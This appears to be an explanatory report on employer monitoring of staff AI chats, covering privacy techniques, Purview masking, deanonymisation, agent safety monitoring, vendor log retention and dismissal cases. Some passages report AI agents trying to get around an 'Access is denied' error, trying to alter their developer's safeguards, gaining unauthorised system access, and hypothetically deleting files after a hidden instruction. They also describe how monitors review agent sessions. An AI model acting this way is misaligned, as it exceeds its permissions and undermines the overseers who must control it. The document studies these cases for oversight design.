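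Both arguments change inside a company. Planting fake chats is easier there because a colleague knows far more about the target than a stranger does, and the firm would probably analyse every chat instead of a sample. But a worker normally has only one account, so if each group must contain 20 accounts, one dishonest colleague cannot fill a group alone, however many fake chats they write.

The summaries can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every chat will find one, and can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its account of letting outside researchers use the system. The firm should let the model answer "nothing notable", and should not investigate a department because of an alarming label.

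### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much one record can affect a published result. It does this by adding random noise. Take two collections of chats, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra chat. An analysis M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here δ is normally a tiny allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Ignoring δ, the extra chat can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and at most about 55 times as likely if ε is 4. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise.

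*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to summaries of chats. The system adds noise when it groups the chats and when it counts the chats in each group. A model then picks keywords from a fixed list for a sample of chats, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, it turns the most common keywords into a summary without using the chats again.

The noise removed a lot of detail. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio. Coverage fell to 72% at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between those two settings. Even the strictest setting had a total ε (the limit on privacy loss) of at least 4. A firm could use such a system to learn what most people do with the assistant, but it would probably miss rare misuse.

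Urania's guarantee limits leaks of sensitive data, to a degree set by ε, but doesn't rule them out. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which applied Urania to prompts for AI images, overstates the guarantee by describing it as making such leaks impossible, even when someone plants instructions. Urania does block the attack used against Clio, because the model that writes the summary sees only keywords.

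Urania's guarantee covers one chat at a time, so it protects a worker who mentions an illness in 30 chats much less than one who mentions it once. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) addresses this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. Google has also built a system that keeps the text of chats from its own staff. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system runs the analysis inside protected hardware. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that a model inside that hardware sorts transcripts into topics, and the system releases only totals with added noise.

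Noise distorts counts for small groups most. Suppose the firm counts chats about a topic, includes at most 20 from each worker, and wants to hide any one worker's whole contribution with an ε of 1. A standard method adds noise that typically shifts the total by about 28 chats up or down. That hardly matters in a company-wide total of 5,000, but it makes the figure for a team of 12 useless.

### False alarms among 100,000 prompts

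Statistics will not reveal that a worker is copying client files to take to a competitor. Software that checks every prompt might catch this, but serious cases are so rare that most of its flags will be false alarms.

Suppose 10 of the firm's 100,000 daily prompts are serious. The first check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A second check covers only the flagged prompts, and keeps 90% of the serious ones and 2% of the false alarms. These numbers are invented, and the firm would have to measure its own.

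| | Serious prompts | Harmless prompts | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% |
| After the second check | About 8 | About 10 | About 45% |

With only the first check, analysts would read 509 extracts a day, which would take 17 hours at two minutes each. Adding the second check would reduce this to about 18 extracts, which would take just over half an hour. Over 250 working days, analysts would read about 2,500 harmless prompts instead of about 125,000.

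The second check also discards some serious cases, which raises the number missed from one a day (250 a year) with the first check alone to almost two a day (about 475 a year). This many misses may be acceptable for passwords if the firm has other ways to detect a stolen one. If a single missed case could cause a disaster, the firm may prefer to read more false alarms.

The benefit also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the firm runs the same model twice with similar instructions, the model will probably flag many of the same harmless prompts both times. The second check should also be software, because a person doing it would read all 509 extracts.

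The firm could have someone read a random sample of unflagged prompts to find out what the checks miss, but this would mean reading prompts from workers with no known link to a problem. Testing the software first with made-up prompts would be less intrusive, although the software may catch these more easily than real ones.

Even after both checks, more than half of the flags are wrong. The firm should therefore not treat a flag as evidence of misconduct, and analysts should see the text without the worker's name.

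### How Microsoft Purview hides names

Microsoft Purview, the compliance software that works with Copilot, is a well-documented example of software that hides names. Its Insider Risk Management part looks for data leaks and theft by staff, and its Communication Compliance part looks for problems such as harassment or the sharing of confidential information.

Purview pseudonymises names by replacing them with codes that an authorised person can reverse, so John Smith might become ANON2340. Microsoft turns this on by default for analysts and investigators in Insider Risk Management, and for analysts in Communication Compliance. The software also separates the administrators who write policies from the investigators who open alerts, and neither can do the other's job. But an administrator can weaken this separation by letting investigators and analysts change what triggers an alert. The firm's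 general IT administrators have no access by default, and an audit log records what administrators do, including when they view a worker's activity.

Purview can roughly follow the stages in the table. Microsoft's *MC947048* advises customers to start with anonymised statistics on risky AI use across the organisation, then create a policy that flags risky prompts.

On May 8, 2026, Microsoft announced in *MC1304292* (2026) that analysts in Insider Risk Management would be able to read prompts and answers linked to a risk indicator even while names stayed hidden. Microsoft planned to make this generally available in mid-June and switch it on by default. Analysts still have to take a separate, authorised step to see a name.

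heise online's *Microsoft Purview* compared revealing identities "while preserving privacy protections" to a square circle. The article concentrates on unmasking, but the bigger change is that analysts can read the text before they unmask anyone. Microsoft lists "no impact to users", yet in the same notice it confirms that the change affects how customers' existing data is accessed. If the Munich works council had agreed in April that analysts would see only risk indicators, the update could have put the firm in breach without anyone there touching a setting.

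The masking also has gaps, according to Microsoft. Names stay visible inside files, in the metadata of files and activities, and on the dashboard of the Triage Agent, an optional AI tool that ranks alerts. If an analyst exports an alert to eDiscovery, the export includes the username, whereas an export to a CSV spreadsheet keeps the code. One setting controls masking for everyone, so an administrator who turns it off reveals the name of every worker with a current or past match.

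A job title can identify someone almost as well as a name. Petri's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management Gets New Unified Alert Experience* describes an expanded profile that shows the office and department of the worker who triggered an alert. According to Microsoft's documentation, profile details are unavailable while masking is on. The firm should check this after each update.

### Why the text can identify its author

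A worker might ask, "I'm the only Portuguese speaker on the Milan tax team. How do I tell my manager I'm leaving?" Anyone who knows the team can identify the worker, even if the software labels the prompt with a code instead of a name.

Language models now also let strangers identify people from transcripts published without names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined the 1,250 interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues had studied, which Anthropic had published without names. They found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, but could not tell how many they had missed because nobody had published the interviewees' identities. The rate was higher in smaller groups. According to Wen and Li, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists from these interviews.

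Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, removed direct identifiers, and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify each person. The five strongest configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models got 15% to 28% right without searching the web. When the six best configurations with web search expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore the low-confidence guesses.

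Removing more names did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still identified 85.3% after software masked the names of people, places and organisations.

Many workers have a much smaller public presence than the people behind these interviews, so a stranger searching the web would probably identify fewer of them. But a firm's analyst may be able to identify them using only the staff directory and a few project names.

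A firm may also hold older chats under the worker's name. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone with such a collection could tell who wrote new, anonymous chats. The researchers converted real chats into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, then matched each anonymous chat with the closest named ones.

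The method correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of coding agent users who had earlier chats on file. For users of a general chatbot, the figure was up to about 10%. In both cases, Pham and colleagues set the method to wrongly match no more than 10% of users who had no earlier chats. The coding agent result comes from only about 30 people. Using software to rewrite the prompts in a different style made almost no difference.

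An office assistant probably falls between these two groups, because people return to the same projects but also ask general questions. Deleting chats after three days helps because it leaves fewer named chats to compare.

Pseudonymised chats therefore remain personal data, and the firm should still limit what the analyst sees. It can show the flagged sentence instead of the whole prompt, and send it to someone who doesn't work with the person who wrote it. It can also use a new code for each alert, so that an analyst cannot build a profile of ANON2340 over several months. The firm should not allow analysts to paste an extract into another AI tool and ask who wrote it.

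### Revealing the name and opening the chat

The firm can often act without anyone learning the worker's name. If a worker has pasted a password into a chat, for example, the software can message them to ask that they change it. But the firm needs to know who the worker is if someone seems to be copying client files before leaving.

In the second case, the analyst writes down what the extract shows and why the firm needs the name. The compliance officer should base the decision on the same extract and reason, without seeing the name first, because a reviewer who learns that the author is a well-known troublemaker may find the evidence more convincing.

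Once the firm has the name, it should normally ask the worker about the chat before opening it in full, because the "client files" may turn out to be a training exercise. If asking first could lead the worker to destroy evidence, the firm can preserve the chat and delay telling them. The officer should then set a date for reconsidering the delay, since it could otherwise continue indefinitely.

Permission to open one chat should not extend to the rest of the worker's history. The approval should specify the conversation and the dates, and rule out searches on forbidden subjects such as union activity. The investigator should also turn off Purview's option to include the surrounding conversation, unless the approval covers it.

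The investigator also needs somewhere to record the reasons for decisions. Microsoft's *MC1430534* (2026) announced notes for this purpose, alongside automatic notes of events in the investigation. A person has to write the reasons because an automatic note can show only that somebody unmasked a worker and when.

### Signs that review has become surveillance

An outsider can compare the list of people who can read chats with the firm's organisation chart to see whether any of them manage the workers being monitored. If the head of sales is also a Purview analyst, masking won't protect the sales team, because their manager will recognise their clients and their writing. A small office with nobody suitable outside the worker's department should send its alerts to another office or an outside reviewer.

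The list must cover every way to access the text. Microsoft has a separate content-viewer role for reading prompts and answers in activity explorer, another part of Purview. Someone with eDiscovery rights can also search the hidden mailbox copies. A firm that restricts its analysts may have forgotten a manager who received one of these roles years ago for another project.

Open-ended searches are another warning sign. Microsoft explains how to set up a Communication Compliance policy that captures 100% of AI chats with no conditions, and suggests it for customers who want "to get a feel for" how their staff use AI. Under such a policy, the invented firm's reviewers would receive 100,000 prompts a day, each with the full message text. Group statistics would answer the same question without showing anyone a chat. Microsoft warns about such a policy only because it could fill up the customer's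 storage.

The firm should also compare the number of unmaskings with the number of written reasons. If the audit log shows 50 unmaskings in a month and the case files contain 40 reasons, someone needs to explain the other ten. Giving only "security" as the reason all 50 times is hardly better. Analysts should be able to dismiss more than half of the alerts as false alarms from the extract alone, so if they unmask the author of nearly every one, hiding names gives workers little protection.

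## Monitoring AI for safety when the logs contain workers' words

The password plan is meant to catch mistakes by people. Once the invented firm gives its staff AI agents that can delete files, send messages and make payments, it also has to look for mistakes by the agents. It can find some of these from a record of what the agent did, which usually reveals less about the worker than a chat does. For others, the firm can't tell whether anything went wrong until it knows what the worker asked for.

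### What each kind of check needs

Safety monitoring includes finding agents that exceed their instructions, finding people who misuse the system, and investigating accidents, each of which requires different records.

Some limits on agents apply regardless of what the worker asks for. If agents are forbidden to open the payroll folder, the firm can detect a breach from the action record alone. But most actions are acceptable for one task and wrong for another, so the firm has to compare the action with the instruction. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop, an instruction that appears only in the chat.

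Misuse by people varies more in the evidence it leaves. If an outsider steals a worker's account, metadata such as unusual hours may reveal the theft, and if a worker copies 3,000 client files, the action record shows it. But a worker who asks the assistant to write fake invoices may leave no evidence except the request. Software can check each prompt as it arrives, so the firm doesn't have to store the harmless ones unless it is looking for misuse that only shows across many requests.

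After an accident, such as an agent emailing customers last year's prices, an investigator needs almost the full record of that session but nothing from other sessions. The cause may also be text that no worker typed. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it. OpenAI concluded that its own developer prompt, the standing instructions for the agent, had encouraged this, and rewrote it. An employer can keep every version of its standing instructions for years with almost no effect on anyone's privacy.

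| Job | Records that often suffice | When the firm needs the worker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent that exceeds its instructions | Actions, plus a list of things agents may never do | When the action is right for some tasks and wrong for others |
| Finding a person who misuses the system | Metadata and actions | When the request is itself the misuse |
| Investigating an accident | Actions, files the agent read, model version, settings and standing instructions | For the session in which the accident happened |

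### An agent deletes 412 files

Suppose a worker in London gives an agent access to a folder of tenders. The action record shows that at 14:32 the agent deleted 412 files, including 38 signed contracts, under that worker's account.

The record of the deletion would look the same whether the worker had typed "Delete everything in this folder", "Remove the duplicate drafts" or "Tell me which files we could delete". If the worker asked to delete everything, the agent followed the instruction, and the firm should ask why one person could give it. If the worker asked to remove only the duplicates, the agent misjudged what counted as a duplicate. If the worker asked only for a list, the agent had no authority to delete anything, and the firm may want to suspend similar agents the same day. An outsider could also have hidden an instruction in one of the files, in which case the investigator needs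 the text of that file.

The investigator needs only the parts of the chat that show the instruction, any later correction, and what the agent told the worker before deleting the files. If the worker had asked about childcare leave an hour earlier in the same chat, the firm can keep that exchange closed to the investigator. The firm can also restore the deleted contracts from a backup before anyone reads the chat.

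The retention schedule causes more trouble, because the firm keeps action records for six months but text for only three days. If nobody notices the contracts are missing until the following month, the firm can still find out what the agent did, but not whether anyone authorised it.

Keeping everyone's text for six months would help show whether a worker authorised an agent's action, but it would intrude heavily on workers' privacy. The firm could instead record the authorisation when the worker gives it. For example, the agent would stop and ask before deleting more than 20 files, and the action record would store the number of files, the time and the worker's "yes". That "yes" wouldn't always show that the worker meant to authorise the action, because people who see 30 such questions a day stop reading them. The firm should therefore ask only before actions that are hard to undo, and keep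 the instruction behind each of those actions for longer than the rest of the chat.

### How AI developers check their own staff's agents

The companies that build AI agents also use them heavily, and they have published more than most employers about how they check their agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so software has to do most of the reading.

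At OpenAI, a language model reviews coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end. As Tarre reported in March, it receives the whole conversation, including the employee's messages, the agent's internal reasoning, and each tool call with its result. It assigns suspicious cases a category and severity level and passes them to human investigators. Over five months, it checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The model also flagged every case that employees had reported.

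Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several checks, including automatic monitoring of staff's Claude Code sessions after the fact, checks on proposed code changes, and whatever colleagues notice in ordinary use. The newsletter Savvymonk, apparently drawing on a related Anthropic report, says the monitoring covers at least 10% of prompts for most employees and that software raises about 10,000 flags a week. Spending two minutes on each flag would occupy eight people full-time, so software presumably discards many of them first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced at the end of August that the company had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

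OpenAI's main argument on staff privacy is that people see only the sessions that look problematic. This does protect staff, and it resembles the staged review described earlier. But neither Tarre's article nor Anthropic's August post gives a storage period for employees' sessions, which is one of the first things a works council would ask for.

The hypothetical firm can copy the order of these checks, in which software reads first and people see only what it flags. It can't simply copy the justification for scanning every session in full, because an agent that formats sales reports in Milan can do far less damage than OpenAI's coding agents, which can inspect the code behind OpenAI's own safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

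### What vendors check for themselves

Vendors also look for customers who use their models for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and may keep their own copies of prompts to do so. A firm could delete all its chats after three days while its vendor still has copies of them in an abuse log.

| Service | Vendor's usual abuse check | What a business can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, which connects a firm's own software to the models | Logs that may include prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days | Approved customers can have the text left out |
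| Anthropic's strongest models, through its API or Claude Code | 30 days of prompts and answers, with human review of flagged cases | Eligible customers can get zero retention or store the text themselves |
| Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI tools | Automated review, then human review of flagged text where necessary | Approved customers can switch off the storage and human review |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Checks in real time, without human review | Nothing to switch off |

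The Copilot entry comes from Microsoft documentation from when the product was still called Copilot for Microsoft 365, so the firm should confirm it before repeating it to staff. For Foundry services in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers located there. Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

OpenAI offers approved API customers two limited exemptions from its abuse logging. "Modified Abuse Monitoring" keeps their text out of the abuse logs, and "Zero Data Retention" also stops some features from storing it. Under either one, OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse. After telling the customer in writing, OpenAI can also withdraw an exemption for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read text that its software has flagged.

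On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping 30 days of prompts and answers for its most capable models, even from customers who had previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in cases such as a safety flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

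According to Anthropic, zero retention covers eligible APIs and Claude Code, but not ordinary office chats in the Claude Enterprise chat window. The hypothetical firm's programmers could therefore have had zero retention in Claude Code while its lawyers did not have it in the chat window.

Many regulated businesses found the June rule difficult to accept. OpenAI responded to the same concern on August 19 by previewing "Private Safety Processing", and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's design, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software searches for patterns across related sessions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

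On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a similar system. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software sends its flags directly to them, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The company planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on two models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a firm that moves to a newer model should check its terms again.

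"Zero retention" in these systems means that the vendor keeps no text, but the employer may have to keep more than before. If the firm needed 30 days of prompts for these checks and routed all its prompts through such a system, it would hold ten times as many as under the three-day plan.

The change also means that the firm's security team, rather than a reviewer at Anthropic, reads the worker's flagged words. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A bank has good reason to prefer this, since its own staff are already cleared to see confidential client papers. The worker may not, because a reviewer at Anthropic would not know them and could not dismiss them, while the security team works for someone who can. The firm should therefore send the vendor's alerts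 through the same stages as its own flags, with the worker's name hidden at first, and mention the alerts in its notice.

### The case for broad logs

Supporters of broad logs argue that serious failures are rare and that companies often discover them late. A firm that checks a random tenth of its agents' sessions will miss a one-off failure nine times out of ten. If it keeps text for only three days, it will never have a full record of an attack that took three weeks.

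Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports them. In July, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and could then run monitoring software over transcripts of its recent internal tests to look for other cases.

Stored text also helped after Anthropic discovered that a filter for biological weapons content had been off for its contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the logging of flagged chats had been off too, so the raw transcripts were the only record of what people had asked. Anthropic had a model check every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's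 own teams. ai.rud.is (2026) reports that in a different internal incident, Anthropic could not confirm its account of events because it had no monitoring record.

These cases are a good reason to keep records of AI tests and of work on dangerous subjects, but they give much less reason to keep a tax team's questions to a drafting assistant. After many ordinary accidents with agents, such as a wrong payment, the firm can get most of what it needs from six months of action records and the instruction that led to the payment. Misuse spread over many chats is the hardest case for a firm that keeps records only briefly. A firm with a real risk of it, such as a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, could justify keeping records for longer for the teams concerned.

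### Does logging drive workers to private tools?

Opponents of broad logging argue that it is disproportionate, an objection the GDPR's balancing test addresses, and that it drives workers to private tools. If the second claim is right, broad logging could make the firm less safe, because the riskiest use would move to accounts the firm cannot monitor.

Hidden use of AI at work is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common than employers' own (70% against 42%). The survey also found that 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools.

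These figures don't show that logging was the reason. Some workers probably used a public chatbot because their employer offered nothing else. Others may have hidden their use because they feared looking lazy or replaceable, which would fit the interviews in which AI use often concealed how little effort a task had taken. Testing the claim would require comparing similar workplaces with and without logging, which neither survey's figures do.

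Research on other kinds of workplace monitoring gives the claim some support. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. They found that monitoring increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less invasive.

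In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were being watched cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, and they found that fair treatment weakened the effect. Cheating on an experimental task is different from opening a private ChatGPT account, so the study is only indirect evidence that monitoring would lead workers to do that.

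A ban on private tools may not help much either. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of staff using their own AI tools, in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policies did. Such a result depends heavily on the model's inputs. Canale and Soulis also argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, but they did not measure this.

I think the evidence shows at most that many workers already hide their AI use and have access to another tool, so they can easily avoid a log they find threatening.

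The size of the effect is unknown, but the invented firm could measure it using totals for the whole office. If use of the assistant in New York fell by a third in the month after the notice went out, and visits to public chatbots rose, logging would be the most likely cause. The employer in the Hamburg case gave up the ability to see such totals when it sent its staff to private accounts.

### Finding private tools without reading chats

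A firm can look for unapproved AI tools without reading what workers type into them. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows computers, to do this. It checks once an hour for signs such as installed AI tools and programs connected to AI services. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it never blocks anything. If it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the worker a notice that names the tool, links to the firm's AI policy and gives a contact address. The worker has to tick a box to close the notice.

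Canale and Soulis treat a worker's tick on the notice as a record that the firm informed the worker, not as consent, and they expect most private employers to rely on legitimate interests. The notice doesn't replace telling the whole workforce in advance. French law, for example, requires employers to inform workers before a device collects information about them. For a program that runs on every laptop every hour, Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume they need an impact assessment.

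The results can harm workers even without the text. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly findings add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. Eight scans a day over 250 working days make 2,000 a year for each worker. The firm doesn't need that history to display a notice, so it could keep only the date it first found each tool. A report that lists tools by laptop, without names, is still personal data, because a laptop usually belongs to one person. In Munich, the program would almost certainly need the works council's agreement, since it can show who broke the AI policy.

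The program flagged none of nine harmless workloads in its main test, but Canale and Soulis ran that test on one laptop with artificial agents. Nobody knows yet how often it would wrongly flag people in a real workforce, so the notice should be worded as a question about the tool and avoid accusing anyone. Canale and Soulis suggest a pilot that collects only totals and shows no notices. Even for that pilot, the firm would have to inform and consult workers first.

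### Comparing the designs

Storing actions and text separately helps most with agents. The security team could search six months of actions freely, while only the compliance officer could open the text, kept in a separate store and linked to the actions by a code. Vendors may not separate the records this way. Claude's transcripts, for example, mix prompts with tool calls, so the firm would have to split them and remove any revealing file names and subject lines from the action record.

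A firm can also keep everything for a few days and only selected cases for longer. Suppose 50 prompts a day lead to a mass deletion or a large payment, and the two-stage check described earlier flags another 18. Keeping those 68 for 90 days would leave 6,120 prompts stored, while keeping all 100,000 a day would leave 9 million. But the firm has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter, and if the software misses a case, the text is gone within days. This design suits failures that the firm can describe in advance, and it works better if the firm keeps the action record after the text is deleted, so that it can still see that something happened.

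A ban on using safety logs in personnel decisions addresses workers' greatest fear, and new products make it more urgent. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Smart Reports, a feature that lets managers generate summaries of how a team uses Claude and sort the work by cost and output. Anthropic says the feature anonymises sessions, but that may do little to hide workers' identities in a team of six.

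The ban has to bind the employer. In Munich, the firm can put it in the works agreement. If the New York office has only a policy, management can change it, unless it is part of a union contract. The ban also needs a narrow exception for serious, deliberate misuse. Otherwise, if the security team caught a worker stealing client files, the firm could do nothing about it.

Aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Airliners carry separate recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, and US rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using the voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. The same reasoning applies to the deleted contracts, because the worker who gave the instruction knows best what they meant by it, and is more likely to explain it honestly, or to report the accident at all, if what they say will not appear in their next appraisal.

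An outside auditor can check whether the employer keeps these promises without reading everyone's chats. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document that included some results of internal monitoring. In a separate project, METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from consumer accounts without receiving the raw transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.

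In METR's review, the company it examined supplied the unpublished evidence, but the invented firm's auditor should choose which access records to inspect. The auditor should compare those records with the written reasons for opening chats, and ask the personnel department where the evidence in recent disciplinary cases came from. The auditor could also have an agent delete dummy files to test whether the alarm goes off and see who receives the worker's text. A yearly audit comes too late for a worker whose manager read a chat months earlier that he or she shouldn't have, so the firm still has to enforce the other limits every day.

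## Using a chat log in discipline, dismissal or court

The invented firm's software flags a prompt from the London office: "Sort this client list by annual fees and tell me who would probably follow me to another firm." The flag passes both automated checks, an analyst reads the extract, and the compliance officer agrees to reveal the name, which belongs to a sales manager. If the manager is planning to take clients to another firm, as the prompt suggests, the employer may have grounds for dismissal.

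### From a flag to a decision

The firm has to save the chat first, because its software will delete it on Friday. It should export that one conversation with its metadata, and note who made the copy and when. A screenshot would be weaker evidence. Clifford Chance's *Workplace Investigations* (2026) reports that employers are already coming across AI-generated fake screenshots of messages, and a worker could accuse the firm of faking one.

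The investigator should then write down the allegation, here that the manager planned to take client data to a competitor. This allegation justifies looking at the flagged chat, the action record for the client list and any emails to private addresses that week, but not the manager's other chats.

The sales manager should have a chance to explain before anyone decides whether this is misconduct. People often use an assistant to try out ideas, so a prompt can be poor evidence of what they meant to do, though it can be better evidence of what they knew. Clifford Chance give the example of a manager who denies witnessing an incident but had asked an AI tool at the time, "do I need to report [x]?" The sales manager's prompt is more ambiguous. The manager may say that the list was for a pay negotiation, to show how many clients would leave if the firm lost its best salesperson. That explanation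 is plausible if the list never left the firm's systems, but not if the manager emailed it to a private address an hour later.

The investigator also has to separate the worker's words from the assistant's. If the assistant suggested saving the list to a private drive and the manager never replied, the log contains a plan that the manager did not write.

A person should make the final decision. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) warn in *Generative AI and dismissal* that relying on generative AI to assess guilt risks making a dismissal unfair. The decision-maker must also take evidence in the worker's favour seriously. In *Nayfeh v Barclays Bank*, summarised by Clifford Chance, a Scottish tribunal found a dismissal unfair because the bank had investigated that kind of evidence less rigorously than evidence against the worker.

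### Has an employer punished anyone over a company AI chat?

As of September 30, 2026, apparently no employer had been publicly shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool (Illingworth, 2026, *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*).

In a Dutch case in November, an employer found ChatGPT conversations about negotiating a severance package on the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave and dismissed the consultant immediately, according to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026). The court considered the use of the laptop during sick leave blameworthy but not serious enough for instant dismissal, and awarded £6,517.42. The employer owned the laptop but may not have owned the ChatGPT account.

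Other cases concern giving information to an outside AI tool. 胡's *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (2026), a *China Youth Daily* report, describes a Beijing insurance company that dismissed an in-house lawyer, Ms Wu, for uploading a table of audit problems to an AI platform. The court ordered the company to keep employing her. The company's rules punished deliberate leaks, but Wu had only wanted to work faster, and no rule banned outside AI tools. The company also failed to prove that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused harm. The judge did not accept that a platform's general practice of keeping users' data proved a serious breach. *员工用AI做PPT遭辞退，公司被判赔4.6万元* (2026), by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, reports that the court ordered the company to pay Wu 46,000 yuan and that managers had recommended AI tools to her.

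Prisk (2026), in *Employee Breaches Confidentiality by Using GenAI*, reports that New Zealand's employment authority found that a worker had breached confidentiality by pasting commercially sensitive material into an AI tool to prepare for a disciplinary investigation.

Employers may be reading company chats despite the lack of cases. Many disputes settle before a hearing, and an employer that finds a suspicious prompt may prefer to base the dismissal on other evidence it then finds, such as an email with a client list attached.

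### The BT dismissals

The best guide to how a British tribunal would treat a chat log is a group of cases about Microsoft Teams messages at British Telecommunications (BT). After someone reported misuse of the company's messaging at its contact centre in Dundee, BT's investigators reviewed about three months of messages.

PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc* describes a chat in which a worker expressed anger at a colleague in words that, taken literally, implied violence. Two others replied in support. BT dismissed both, saying that their messages "could be deemed as inciting violence and hate against a fellow BT employee". The Employment Tribunal found both dismissals unfair in *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026). Illingworth reports awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and quotes the judge's finding that the managers "had approached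 matters with a completely closed mind". The tribunal thought BT should have investigated more widely and considered a lighter penalty. Vioque's *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* (2026) reports that BT had also not trained staff in how to use the platform.

The Employment Tribunal case *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, which appears to come from the same investigation, shows in more detail how a search can mislead. BT's investigators searched its systems for language that looked worrying and found that Jack Caird had sworn at a colleague and called him an Arab. Caird was teasing a fan of the football club Dundee United, whose supporters are nicknamed "the Arabs".

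The search also found a message about Islamophobia Awareness Month in which Caird wrote, "cos thats what this nation needs right now". BT's managers read this as hostility to Muslims. Caird said he was only questioning whether the event needed to last a month. His previous message, "a full month iy", supported his explanation, but neither the manager who dismissed him nor the one who heard his appeal could explain why they had disregarded it.

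Caird's line manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute meeting without asking him any questions, and two days later recommended treating the case as gross misconduct. BT then dismissed Caird, one of 12 people it dismissed in all, partly for failing to report colleagues' offensive replies, a charge its letter had not included. Under British law, an employer must genuinely believe the misconduct happened, have reasonable grounds for that belief and have investigated reasonably, but it does not have to prove the misconduct beyond doubt. Dismissal must also be a reasonable response. BT failed most of these tests and had to pay £10,926.46.

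The same mistakes would be easy to make with AI assistant logs. A search for "kill" would find a programmer asking how to kill a process, and an extract showing only the flagged sentence could leave out the line that explains it. Hiding the surrounding text protects privacy when an analyst first looks at a flag, but the decision-maker at a disciplinary hearing needs enough of the conversation to understand the flagged sentence.

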